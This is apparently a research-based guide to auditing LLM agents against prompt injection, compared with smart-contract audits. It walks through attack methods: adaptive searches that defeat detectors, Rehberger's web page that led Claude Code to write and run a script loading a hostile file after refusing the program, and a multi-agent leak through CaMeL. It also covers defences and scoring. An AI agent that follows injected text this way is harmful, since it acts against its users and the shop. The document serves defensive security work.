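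This test was small, and the researchers chose its tasks because they were easy to break, but three of the four comparisons showed the same pattern. Both tools have checks to encourage variety, but these measure differences in wording, and RL-Hammer passed its own by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. An audit report that mentions thousands of attacks should therefore also give the number of techniques.

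### When the attacker adapts

Statistical bounds describe attacks like the ones in the test. A real attacker can study the product and choose a different kind.

*The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes attempts to attack Auto Mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code that replaces requests for the user's permission with an automatic safety check. A firm hired by Anthropic ran 72 scenarios ten times each and recorded no successful attacks. Treating the 720 runs as independent gives an upper bound of about 0.4% on the attack success rate. Security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack for that product that worked in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of attempts.

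Rehberger's web page contained no harmful instruction. It led the assistant to download and unpack an archive, but the assistant refused to run the program inside. Instead, it wrote its own script and ran it in the attacker's folder, where the script loaded a hostile file with the same name as a standard component. A check for whether the assistant had obeyed a harmful instruction would have missed the attack. The firm's result of zero and Rehberger's rate can both be right, because the firm's scenarios were not a random sample of everything an attacker might try.

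Nasr and colleagues studied this gap across 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Their attacks repeatedly proposed a text, scored the result, selected the best attempts and used them to write better ones. Some versions trained an attacking model through rewards. Another was a search in which a model rewrote earlier attempts, with up to 800 tries per scenario. They also held their AgentDojo contest, with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

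These are some of the search results on 80 AgentDojo cases, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the model. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed when nobody attacked it.

| Defence | One fixed attack | Adaptive search | Median tries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting: markers separate trusted text from outside text | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
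| Prompt sandwiching: the user's request appears again after the outside text | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard: a small model looks for injections | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| PIGuard: a stricter detector | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| MELON: a second run without the user's request exposes suspicious tool calls | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |

Part of the difference comes from the number of attempts, since the fixed attack had only one template. But even against PIGuard, the median search needed fewer than 50 tries, which an attacker could make in an afternoon. With no added defence, the smaller model GPT-5 Mini resisted the fixed attack in every case, but the search succeeded in 75% of them.

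The attackers had some advantages that a supplier of the shop would lack. For example, the search received the detectors' confidence scores, which showed whether it was getting closer to success. Security researchers usually assume a well-informed attacker because secrets about a defence tend to leak. Knowledge of the defence helped against MELON but wasn't essential. On another model, the search succeeded 76% of the time without it and 95% with it.

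Nasr and colleagues also left out defences that fix the sequence of tool calls before the agent reads any outside text. Their attack could not have worked against these defences in most of the chosen scenarios. Such designs suit only some tasks, but they are an important exception to the paper's bleak results. The shop could use one for a customer who only wants to know where a parcel is. The code would permit only an order lookup and a reply, so no text in the order could add a refund.

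Newer defences have narrowed the gap between ready-made attacks and repeatedly rewritten ones, but have not closed it. The researchers who compared PISmith and RL-Hammer also built PIPETTE, which rewards an attacking tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent on the results. Help Net Security reports that ready-made attacks succeeded in less than 0.5% of attempts against the trained agents, while attackers who kept rewriting their texts for about 250 tries exploited up to 10% of the 40 weak spots.

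### Choosing the attackers

An audit of the shop's assistant can draw on four sources of attacks.

| Source | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test set | Cheap and exactly repeatable, so it can compare two versions of the assistant | Developers may have trained on the same attacks or similar ones |
| Automated tool with prepared attacks | Covers many known techniques in hours | Doesn't know what would hurt this shop |
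| Adaptive search | Learns from the assistant's responses | Can get stuck on one trick or exploit a faulty success check |
| Human testers | Notice unusual features of the product and invent new approaches | Expensive, and their skill varies |

Nvidia's garak and Microsoft's PyRIT are free tools commonly used for automated testing. Garak works much like a conventional vulnerability scanner. It sends a model large sets of prepared attacks, called probes, and runs detectors on the replies. PyRIT provides components for building attacks. It can translate or encode a text, send it, and use one model to score the reply and another to write the next message, so it can run either a fixed list of prompts or a simple adaptive attack.

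Both tools are easiest to use on a chat window. To test the path from a supplier's document to a refund, the testers would have to write their own code to upload the document and check the payment records.

Fixed tests also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models score so well on commonly used robustness tests that the tests can no longer show improvement. OpenAI responded by training a model to find new attacks.

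In experiments by Nasr and colleagues, humans found attacks that an automated search missed. Both attempted the same 29 scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them, and the human participants together succeeded in all of them. This comparison favours the humans, because up to several hundred people worked on each scenario while the search ran once. Only three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two.

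A contest's success rate per submission is a poor measure of a defence, however. In the same contest, 28.8% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash without a defence and 43.7% with Spotlighting. Spotlighting probably didn't weaken the model that much. People submitted different numbers of attacks, and some may have sent the same working text many times, which would raise the rate. The contest also lists a 0.0% success rate against GPT-5 in one challenge, although competitors defeated every challenge. The few successes were presumably rounded down to zero.

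For the shop, it makes sense to start with inexpensive methods and have human testers work on the paths where an attack could do the most damage. The testers should know which defences are in place, as Nasr and colleagues recommend, and they should have time to try an idea, read the logs and try again.

### Rates in developers' system cards

When developers release a model, they often publish a system card, a report on its capabilities and safety tests. By 2026, some cards included success rates for prompt injection. The table lists several figures from that year and how each was counted.

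| Model and month | Test | Counting | Reported figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Coding, no safeguards | 200 attempts | 0% succeeded |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Using a computer screen, no safeguards | Within 200 attempts | 78.6% succeeded |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Using a computer screen, with safeguards | Within 200 attempts | 57.1% succeeded |
| Claude Opus 4.8, May | Browser, no safeguards | Per attempt | 31.5% succeeded |
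| Claude Opus 4.8, May | Browser, with safeguards | Per attempt | 0.5% succeeded |
| Claude Opus 5, July | Gray Swan's test of indirect injection | Within 15 attempts | 2.0% succeeded |
| GPT-6 Sol, October | OpenAI's test of indirect injection | Robustness score | 97.13% resisted |

The figures for Opus 4.8 come from a second VentureBeat article, and those for Opus 5 come from Schneier (2026), *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. The GPT-6 Sol score comes from a news article, Cross (2026), *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, so it warrants a little more caution than a figure from OpenAI's own report.

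The figures for GPT-6 Sol and Opus 5 come from different tests, and the Opus 5 figure allows the attacker 15 attempts. A buyer therefore can't subtract GPT-6 Sol's 97.13% from 100% and conclude from the remaining 2.87% that it is slightly weaker than Opus 5. The origin of the attacks also matters. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5, an earlier model, covered only attacks that OpenAI already knew, on connections to outside services.

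Where a model reads the hostile text can matter more than which model it is. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in the coding test but failed most of the scenarios on a computer screen. Safeguards also affect the result, and a company that uses the model through another product may not have the same ones. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were independent and typical of real attacks, the 95% upper bound on the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeds would still be about 2.3%.

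Results from the same test are easier to compare. According to Schneier, the Opus 5 card also gives results for other companies' models on Gray Swan's test. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 3.1% of the time on a single attempt and 20.0% of the time within 15 attempts, while Meta's Muse Spark failed 16.5% of the time within 15. If GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts had been independent, its failure rate within 15 would have been about 38%, so they were again far from independent. These comparisons are useful, but a developer chooses which comparisons with its competitors to publish.

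In December 2026, Gray Swan began publishing results itself. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon failed within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time, while Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which came last, failed 94.3% of the time. Gray Swan (2026) also does private evaluations for AI developers, but says it pays for the public ones itself and controls what they report. It developed 12 of the tracker's other tests with Nvidia.

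The shop can use such figures to choose between models, but they can't replace a test of its own assistant.

### What would full coverage mean?

When a smart contract fuzzer stops, it can report which parts of the code its transactions reached. If it reached 57 of 60 branches, an auditor can read the other three and work out what input would reach them. Full coverage wouldn't prove the contract safe, since a branch can work for one amount and fail for another.

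There is no accepted measure of this kind for the texts a model might receive. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible texts that are 100 tokens long. Most are gibberish, but nobody has a list of the meaningful ones or a reliable way to tell which ones would affect the model alike. Changing a few words can matter a great deal, as the misspelled Comet exploit showed.

Researchers have tried to group attacks instead. Zou and colleagues used software to convert successful attacks into lists of numbers, then looked for clusters, which roughly matched broad strategies such as imitating a system message. Clustering can show that a thousand attacks use only a few strategies, but it can't show what share of all effective strategies the testers have found, because it covers only the attacks they already have.

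The Good–Turing estimate, a statistical method from wartime codebreaking, partly answers how many attempts are enough. It uses the number of items seen only once to predict how often something new will appear. Suppose the shop's testers have 40 successful attacks, and six of them each use a technique that none of the others use. The chance that the next success will use a new technique is then about 6/40, or 15%, so it would be premature to stop. If every technique has appeared several times, more work by the same testers will probably find few new techniques.

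The estimate assumes that the testers continue in the same way, so it can't predict what someone with different experience would find. It also depends on how finely they divide the techniques. Still, it gives the client a better reason for stopping than running out of budget. For each path, the report should give the number of techniques, texts and runs, the success rate of each text that worked, and how long people spent adapting their attacks. The client can then see that 3,000 failed runs of five old techniques are weaker evidence of security than 300 failed runs by someone who kept changing the attack.

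## How are findings rated and fixed, and does the result last?

Suppose the testers find that a false claim in a delivery note gets the shop's assistant to refund a 150-dollar vase that arrived intact, but only in one run out of fifty. The shop has to decide how urgent the flaw is and what to change, and it wants to know how long the fix will last. Smart contract auditors rarely have to rate a flaw that appears only in some runs, because an exploit that works on their copy of the blockchain works every time from the same state.

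### One refund, three ratings

Auditors of conventional software usually rate findings with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores each from 0 to 10. In version 4.0, the auditor picks a value for each of eleven base metrics, listed in Sophos' *Prioritizing patching*. Five describe how hard the attack is, including whether the attacker needs an account. The other six describe harm to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the attacked system and of systems connected to it.

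Intigriti's *Rethinking CVSS scoring systems amidst AI safety and security*, from a company that runs bug bounties, argues that ordinary CVSS can handle a prompt injection that makes a support chatbot call a back-office tool. For the refund, a reasonable set of values is an attack over the internet by someone with a customer's account, a small effect on the integrity of the shop's records, and no leak or outage. That gives 5.3, which counts as medium. (One of the worked examples that OWASP published for its own scoring system, about missing logs, has the same values and the same score.)

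Assessors are likely to disagree about a metric called attack requirements, which can be "none" or "present". "Present" applies when success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control, including when the attacker may have to launch the attack several times. An assessor who thinks this describes an attack that works one time in fifty will select "present", which lowers the score to 2.3, or low. Another may argue that fifty emails cost nothing and select "none". Both choices are defensible. Rapid7 (2023) notes that the base score measures severity and that nobody should use it alone to assess risk. CVSS has extra metrics for assessing risk, such as whether attackers already use the flaw, but no CVSS metric records an attack's success rate.

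Smart contract auditors more often combine impact with likelihood. Their grids differ, but this one is typical:

| | High impact | Medium impact | Low impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| High likelihood | Critical | High | Medium |
| Medium likelihood | High | Medium | Low |
| Low likelihood | Medium | Low | Low |

If the refund function enforces the limit for each order, one success costs the shop 150 dollars, so the impact is low. The likelihood depends on whether the assessor considers one attempt or many. A single attempt succeeds 2% of the time, so the finding is rated low. But 200 independent attempts succeed at least once about 98% of the time, which raises the rating to medium. In a contract audit, likelihood usually means the chance that the conditions for an attack arise and that someone exploits them, so auditors seldom need to consider repeated attempts.

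OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), now at version 0.8, starts from the CVSS score and adds an amount for the agent's capabilities:

AIVSS = (C + (10 − C) × F/10 × T) × M

C is the CVSS 4.0 score. F is the sum of ten factors, each of which the assessor sets at 0, 0.5 or 1. T is 0.97 if somebody has demonstrated the attack, and M runs from 1 for weak or missing mitigations down to 0.67 for strong ones. The shop's assistant might get these factors:

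| Factor | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1 | It issues refunds without approval |
| Tools | 0.5 | It can change things, but only through a few limited tools |
| Language | 1 | Ordinary text influences which tool runs |
| Context | 0.5 | It acts on a narrow set of records |
| Non-determinism | 1 | The same email can lead to different actions |
| Opacity | 0.5 | The logs show tool calls but not the reasons for them |
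| Persistence | 1 | Memory notes last between conversations |
| Changing identity, other agents, self-modification | 0 each | It has none of these |

F is therefore 5.5. With a CVSS score of 5.3 and no mitigation, the result is 5.3 + 4.7 × 0.55 × 0.97, or about 7.8, which is rated high. With a CVSS score of 2.3, the result is 6.4, which is rated medium.

| Method | Assessor considers one attempt | Assessor assumes repeated attempts |
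|---|---|---|
| CVSS 4.0 | 2.3, low | 5.3, medium |
| Impact and likelihood | Low | Medium |
| AIVSS 0.8 | 6.4, medium | 7.8, high |

The same finding can therefore be rated low, medium or high. Oddly, AIVSS also raises the score for non-determinism but has no term for the attack's success rate, although OWASP writes that assessors of agents need to think in terms of probability. The attack that fails 49 times in 50 scores 7.8. If the assistant's behaviour never varied and the attack worked every time, the non-determinism factor would be 0 and the score would be 7.4.

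AIVSS scores also cluster near the top of the scale. OWASP's ten worked examples have CVSS scores from 2.1 to 9.4 but AIVSS scores from 7.1 to 10.0, so all ten are rated high or critical. OWASP advises readers to compare severity bands rather than decimals and never to average scores. That is sensible, but it gives a client with ten such findings little help in deciding which to fix first.

The report should therefore give the success rate, the number of runs, the loss per success and any limit on attempts beside the severity label. If the shop's code stops the assistant from handling more than ten emails about one order, the attacker's chance of getting the refund falls to about 18%, but the CVSS base score might not change.

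### What counts as a repair?

Swapping two steps in the vault removes the re-entry flaw. An auditor can use the new order to explain why a second withdrawal fails, then replay the exploit to confirm it.

Suppose the shop instead adds a sentence to the system prompt that tells the model to ignore claims in delivery notes. The testers repeat the attack 100 times and see no refund. If the sentence had no effect, they would still see no refund in 100 runs about 13% of the time (0.98¹⁰⁰). They need 149 runs without a refund to bring that chance below 5%. If the sentence halves the attack's success rate from 2% to 1%, they need roughly 2,300 runs before the change and another 2,300 after it for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. All these runs use the old wording of the attack, which a real attacker can change.

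The same goes for a filter that looks for suspicious text. Both may be worth having, but the report should call them reductions and give the rates before and after.

A better option is for the shop to stop the order lookup from returning delivery notes, which the assistant doesn't need to answer most emails. The text of the notes then never reaches the model, so rewording an attack in them can't get around the fix. An auditor can confirm this by reading one function. Attacks through emails, product sheets and memory notes remain possible.

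A useful test of a proposed repair is to assume the attacker writes the model's output and check whether the forbidden result is still impossible. The refund limit can pass this test because the refund function calculates the total itself. The photograph rule is harder to enforce because, although code can require an attached image, someone or something still has to judge whether it shows a broken vase.

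### Fewer powers, approvals and outside checks

When an agent's capabilities add more to an AIVSS score than the underlying flaw does, OWASP recommends restricting the agent by giving it less autonomy, fewer tools, shorter memory or more human oversight. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) describes a paper by eleven researchers from companies and universities that takes the same approach. Their designs prevent an agent from solving arbitrary tasks, so that injected text cannot give it a new one. The shop could lower the limit for automatic refunds to 40 dollars and send larger refunds to a clerk. This would stop the vase attack however the delivery note is worded, but it would take up some of the clerk's time.

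The approval screen should show the clerk the order record and the photograph rather than the model's summary, which may repeat the attacker's claim that staff have already agreed. Clerks who approve hundreds of honest requests a day also stop looking closely. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) warn of both this fatigue and attempts to persuade the approver. It makes sense to require approval only for the few actions that would do serious harm.

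Code outside the model can make some of these decisions without a person. *Kairos* (2026) describes a system that checks where each value in a proposed action, such as a payment's recipient, came from. A recipient that appears only in untrusted text fails the check unless it matches a trusted one. The system sends unclear cases to another model, which adds 17.7% to token use in ordinary runs and 33.6% under attack. Some adaptive attacks still succeed by getting that model to approve the action, especially when the user has asked the agent to follow a document's instructions.

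### How CaMeL works

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, describes CaMeL, a system that keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the tools. CaMeL builds on an idea that Willison published in 2023, in which one model can use tools but reads only trusted requests, while another reads untrusted text and has no tools.

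Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the design with a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting:

1. The planning model reads only the user's request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the email, extracts an address and sends the reminder.
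2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. The planning model doesn't see the email.
3. To get the address, the interpreter gives the email to a quarantined model, which has no tools and has to return an email address.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and permitted readers. The address came from the email, so it counts as untrusted too.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a policy written in code. In this example, the assistant may send email only to a trusted recipient, so the interpreter asks the user before sending to an unknown address.

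Hidden instructions in the email to forward the whole inbox would fail because the email can't add steps to the program. But the email could still trick the quarantined model into returning the attacker's address instead of Bob's. Willison's original idea didn't prevent this, and CaMeL's labels and policies are meant to catch it.

### What CaMeL achieves and costs

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's simulated bank. They have a rival system, so their figures deserve a little caution, but they measured CaMeL with its policies both off and on. (Some of the attacked runs did not finish, and the table counts only those that did.)

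| Setting | Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies off | GPT-5.2 | 67% | 1 of 240 |
| Policies off | MiMo-v2.5 | 71% | 4 of 382 |
| Policies on | GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| Policies on | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |

The fixed plan alone stopped nearly every attack. Garby and colleagues explain that in 97 of the 144 pairings of a task and an attack, the attacker needed a step that the user's task would never include. For example, an attack that sends money fails if the user only asked for a summary of recent payments.

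Turning the policies on stopped the remaining attacks but reduced the useful work the agent completed by almost half. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to act on an untrusted file, for example by paying a bill, and a strict policy can't allow that only for legitimate files. The benchmark has only 16 banking tasks, each run three times, so the completion rates could easily be off by 20 percentage points or more.

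CaMeL has other drawbacks. *ToolFence* (2026) found it much slower than filters and defensive prompts, partly because the planning model has to write whole programs. Somebody also has to write and update the policies. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge this burden and the risk that users tire of approval requests and agree to everything.

### What CaMeL leaves unprotected

CaMeL protects the choice of actions better than their content. An email can still make the quarantined model write a false summary, which the program then sends to the right person. A user can also deliberately hand over control, as in one banking task where the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With the policies off, the planning model sometimes wrote a program that looked up each instruction in the file and ran the matching tool, which again let the attacker choose freely among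 the tools.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists three gaps: trust in the first request, manipulated output, and side channels, which reveal secrets indirectly, for example through how long a step takes. The first is the serious one for the shop. CaMeL assumes that whoever makes the request is honest, but the shop's requests come from customers, any of whom may be the attacker.

The shop can get around this if its developers write the plans in advance. A quarantined model sorts each email into a category such as parcel tracking, refund or other, and code runs the plan for that category. A hostile email can't create a new plan, but it can influence which category the model chooses, including refund, so the refund plan needs its own checks.

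Two papers from 2026 tried CaMeL in harder settings. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues) adapted it to agents that click and type on a computer screen. The planning model can't see the screen, so it has to prepare for every pop-up and error beforehand. The average plan contained 41 tool calls, compared with about 5 in AgentDojo, and the agent kept at most 57% of the performance of the best unprotected models. An attacker could also disguise an advertisement as a cookie notice. The plan already included closing cookie notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement without leaving its plan.

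Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, connected three agents that each ran CaMeL without additional policies. The user asked a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. A database agent fetched the records, one of which contained an attacker's instruction to email the data to an outside address. Both agents treated the record as data. But the coordinator then put the summary into its message to a notification agent, which treated the whole message as a trusted request and emailed the applicants' data to the attacker.

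Their repair sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. On a benchmark they built from AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when CaMeL protected each agent separately, and 0.0% with the repair. The flaw doesn't affect the shop's assistant, which works alone, but it would if the shop added a second agent.

### Microsoft's FIDES

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES, which plans one step at a time so it can react to what it finds. Every value has two labels, one for whether its source is trusted and one for who may read it. When the agent combines values, the result takes the stricter label of each kind. The context has labels too, so one untrusted email makes the whole context untrusted and blocks any later action that requires a trusted context.

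To avoid this, FIDES stores untrusted results in variables and shows the planning model only the variables' names. If the planner needs information from an email, it can query a quarantined model that can only answer yes or no, or choose from a short list. A yes-or-no answer can be wrong, but it can't contain an instruction. For example, the planner can check whether an email asks for a meeting and, if so, have the quarantined model extract the date directly into a variable for the calendar tool.

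Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. An unprotected agent allowed 152 real injections. FIDES allowed 21 with its policies off and none with them on, so the policies matter more in FIDES than in CaMeL. FIDES lets its planner open a variable and read the untrusted text inside, and only a policy stops any attack that follows.

The paper's introduction reports that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent, but the basic agent in that comparison is restricted by the same strict policies. Averaged over the four applications, FIDES completed about 50% of ordinary tasks, the restricted basic agent 42%, and the unprotected one 84%. With the reasoning model o1, FIDES's lead over the restricted agent grew to 16 points.

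The researchers also labelled as untrusted exactly the fields that the benchmark's attacks use. A shop has no list of the fields attackers will use, and if it labels delivery notes as trusted because they come from its own database, FIDES will let through any instructions in them.

Both systems now have successors. *SPA* (2026) applies this kind of tracking to agents that keep working across many requests, and *CaMeLoT* (2026) adds checks on a plan before it runs.

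### What can anybody prove?

The simplest proof about the shop's assistant doesn't involve the model. An auditor can treat its output as an unknown, as in the verification of the vault, and prove that for every possible output the refund function keeps

R(o) ≤ min(200, P(o))

This is a proof about ordinary code, and it still holds if the shop changes models.

Proofs about the flow of information are more ambitious. Roughly, the aim is to show that

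P(z | t, u) = P(z | t, u′)

Here t is the trusted input, u and u′ are any two versions of the untrusted text, and z is a result that only trusted data may affect. If the equation holds, an attacker who changes the untrusted text can't change the probabilities of z. Garby and colleagues proved a version of this for a small programming language that agents can write, and checked the proof with Lean, a program for verifying mathematics. Their version doesn't cover what someone could learn from whether a program finishes.

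They also showed why testing isn't enough, with an error in how CaMeL labels data. Suppose a program must not reveal whether a bank balance is above some threshold:

1. Set A and B to true.
2. If the balance is above the threshold, set A to false.
3. If A is true, set B to false.
4. If B is true, send an email.

The program sends an email only when the balance is above the threshold, so the email gives the secret away. But in that case the program skips the change in step 3. CaMeL labels only the changes that a program actually makes, so B never gets the secret label and the policy allows the email. (The planning model writes the program before any untrusted text arrives, so an attacker would need it to write something this peculiar. Still, a tester could run thousands of normal tasks and never notice.)

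Randori, an agent built by Garby and colleagues, completed 75% of the ordinary banking tasks with GPT-5.2. Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both cases, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill as a file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file. Randori can follow instructions in such a file because of a step called endorsement, which deliberately marks untrusted data as trusted. Removing endorsement blocks the attack but also makes some ordinary tasks fail. With Qwen3.7-plus, removing it lowered the completion rate from 75% to 62.5%.

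The theorem doesn't ensure that developers label each data source correctly or put a check in front of every dangerous tool, and it doesn't prevent a planning model from endorsing too much.

Proofs about smart contracts have similar limits. An auditor might prove that a lending contract never lends more than 75% of the collateral's value at the quoted price. An attacker who manipulates that price can still empty the contract without violating the theorem, because the specification didn't require the price to be fair. A better specification could at least restrict which prices the contract accepts. The shop's problem is harder to solve because it wants to pay only customers whose goods arrived broken, and a proof can guarantee that the code checked for a photograph but not that the vase in it broke in the post.

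### How long does the result last?

A smart contract auditor can specify the exact bytecode (the compiled program on the blockchain) that the report covers. If the code at an address matches that bytecode and nobody can replace it, the findings about that code remain valid.

Many contracts, however, can be upgraded. In a common arrangement, users call a small contract that stores the address of a second contract and runs the code there. Whoever controls upgrades can change the stored address. The small contract's bytecode stays the same, so a user who compares only that bytecode with the audit report will find a match even after the developers have replaced the code it runs. The user also has to check the stored address and who can change it.

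A contract's outside dependencies can also change while its code stays the same. A price source may lose most of its trading volume, which makes the price cheaper to manipulate, or a token's owner may upgrade the token. In 2019 Ethereum raised the cost of some basic operations, and a few contracts that had relied on the old costs stopped working properly.

The shop's assistant changes far more often, and comparing versions of the code won't reveal every change. The provider may update the model, staff edit documents every day, and each conversation can add a memory note. Retesting everything after every change would be impractical, so the audit report should list which changes require a retest.

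| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New model, model version or settings | Every path where only the model's behaviour prevents harm, with both saved and new attacks |
| New wording in the system prompt or tool descriptions | The saved attacks and a set of ordinary tasks |
| New tool, wider permissions or a second agent | The threat model first, then direct calls to the tool and attacks on each new path |
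| New group that can upload documents or write to memory | Access rules, and indirect injection from that group's accounts |
| Routine edits to documents | Nothing by hand; scheduled tests are enough |
| Change to the refund function or another check in code | That code, with direct calls; attacks through the model add little |
| Newly published attack technique | That technique, even if the shop has changed nothing |

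The last row also applies to smart contracts. An auditor working before flash loans existed might have dismissed price manipulation because the attacker would have needed a large amount of money.

### Continuous tests and periodic audits

Software can run the saved attacks every night. At the earlier estimate of 9 cents per run, 200 runs cost 18 dollars. Suppose 2% of the attacks normally succeed, about four a night, and the shop sets an alarm for ten or more. If the runs are independent, the alarm will go off by chance about three times a year. If a model update raises the rate to 10%, the alarm will almost certainly go off that night. If the rate only doubles to 4%, the alarm has a little over a one in four chance of going off each night, so the shop may need several days to notice.

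Rerunning the attacks every night is much better than waiting for next year's audit, particularly because a provider can change a model without announcing it. But the nightly run only covers attacks the testers already know. Developers who see the same 200 attacks every morning will be tempted to adjust the prompt until those fail, which may not stop a new one. The run also won't detect that the shop's suppliers have started uploading spreadsheets, which nobody put in the threat model.

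A periodic audit brings in people who look for such things, but the application can change between audits. An audit in January gives little assurance about a refund tool that the shop adds in March. It seems best to run the saved attacks on a schedule and after each change to the model or prompt, and to bring the testers back when the assistant gets a new capability or a new source of text. A yearly audit is a reasonable minimum for a shop that makes few such changes. The testers should add each successful new attack to the saved set before they leave.

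The live system can provide evidence too. A clerk could compare 50 randomly chosen refunds a week with the photographs and delivery records. If an untested attack causes one refund in twenty, each week's sample has a 92% chance of including at least one of those refunds.

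## How well do these audits work?

Nobody can fully grade an audit, because that would take a complete list of the product's flaws. Researchers have instead counted the flaws auditors find and studied past attacks to see what could have stopped them. They have far more such evidence about smart contracts than about language-model applications.

### What contract auditors find

*What are the Actual Flaws in Important Smart Contracts* (Groce, Feist and colleagues, 2019) examines 23 audits by Trail of Bits, the firm that built Slither. The audits took one to twelve person-weeks each and produced 246 findings in total. The researchers rated each flaw by the damage it could do and how hard it was to exploit, and focused mostly on the 27 that were both severe and easy to exploit.

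Missing or faulty input checks made up 36% of all findings and 10 of the 27 worst. Reentrancy, perhaps the most famous smart contract flaw, made up only 2% of all findings and none of the 27 worst.

As far as Groce and colleagues could tell, people found all 27 by analysing the code themselves. In their reports, the auditors credited a tool with only four of the 246 findings, though tools may have helped with others. The researchers then estimated how many of the flaws a tool could have found.

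| Method | All 246 findings | The 27 worst |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing or symbolic execution, mostly with hand-written properties | 37% | 63% |
| Static analysis | 26% | 33% |
| At least one of these | Just over 50% | 78% |

These estimates are generous, because they assume that someone thinks of the right property to test and that the tool then reaches a state that violates it. But a separate team classified public findings from two other audit firms and got nearly the same overall shares, 51% and 52%. Contracts with extensive unit tests, which developers write to check one function at a time, had about 11 findings each, and so did contracts with weak unit tests.

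Three of the four researchers worked for Trail of Bits, although all but five of the reports are public, so others can check them. The bigger limitation is that the study covers only flaws the auditors found. If an audit reported ten flaws, the code might have contained eleven or forty.

### Attacks that tools could have prevented

*Smart Contract and DeFi Security Tools* (Chaliasos, Charalambous and colleagues, 2023) tested five automated tools on the contracts involved in 127 real attacks, which caused $2.3 billion in losses. The tools had rules for the kinds of flaw behind 32 of the attacks, and they found the flaw in 11 cases, or 9% of the 127. Preventing those 11 attacks would have saved about $150 million.

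All 11 attacks used re-entry. Slither found all of them, Mythril, a symbolic execution tool, found one, and the other three tools found none. The most common causes were missing logic or checks (42 attacks) and manipulated prices (29), and none of the tools had rules for either. Slither also reported 69 other re-entry problems, most of which were probably false alarms or harmless.

Tools that need hand-written properties might have prevented 47 attacks, according to Chaliasos and colleagues, but they didn't run any.

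The 9% is far below the 78% from the Trail of Bits audits, partly because the five tools ran without those hand-written properties. The 9% also probably understates how much the tools prevent. If a developer used Slither to find and fix a re-entry flaw, no attack followed and the contract never entered the list of 127. The figure also measures tools rather than audits, and most auditors don't depend heavily on tools. In the researchers' survey, 76% of auditors spent no more than a fifth of their time using them.

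### The Balancer loss

Four audit firms had reviewed the code of Balancer, an exchange made of smart contracts, before an attacker emptied many of its token pools on 3 November 2025. Estimates of the loss range from "more than $100M" to $128.64 million, the figure in Check Point Research's *How an Attacker Drained $128M from Balancer Through Rounding Error Exploitation*.

Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), who work for OpenZeppelin, one of the four firms, explain the flaw. Before a trade, the contract multiplied the amount of a token by a factor that included its exchange rate, then rounded down:

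17 × 1.058 ≈ 17.99, rounded down to 17

The 17 means 17 of the token's smallest units, which are worth almost nothing. Losing a fraction of a unit to rounding doesn't matter in an ordinary trade, but in one this small it removed more than 5% of the value, so the attacker paid too little. Each time, the attacker traded the pool down to tiny balances, made the underpriced trade and then restored the balances. Balancer let users combine many trades and settle only at the end, so the attacker could repeat this dozens of times in one batch.

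The history of the code shows how the flaw got past the auditors.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February–March 2021 | OpenZeppelin audits the first pools. The rounding is harmless because the factor doesn't yet include an exchange rate. |
| April 2021 | Trail of Bits finds other rounding flaws with a fuzzer and writes the developers a guide to rounding. |
| July–September 2021 | The developers add exchange rates to the factor in several new types of pool. OpenZeppelin's second audit covers other pools. |
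| October 2021 | Trail of Bits reports the rounding problem in one of the new types but rates its severity "undetermined". |
| September 2022 | Trail of Bits reviews the type of pool that the attacker later targets. The scope excludes a library that does its arithmetic. |

The flaw exploited in the Balancer hack was never in OpenZeppelin's audit scope. Trail of Bits had reported it in a related pool four years earlier, but couldn't tell whether anyone could exploit it there. The firm had also recommended fuzzing every rounding operation. Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) confirms that the attacker used the same vulnerability.

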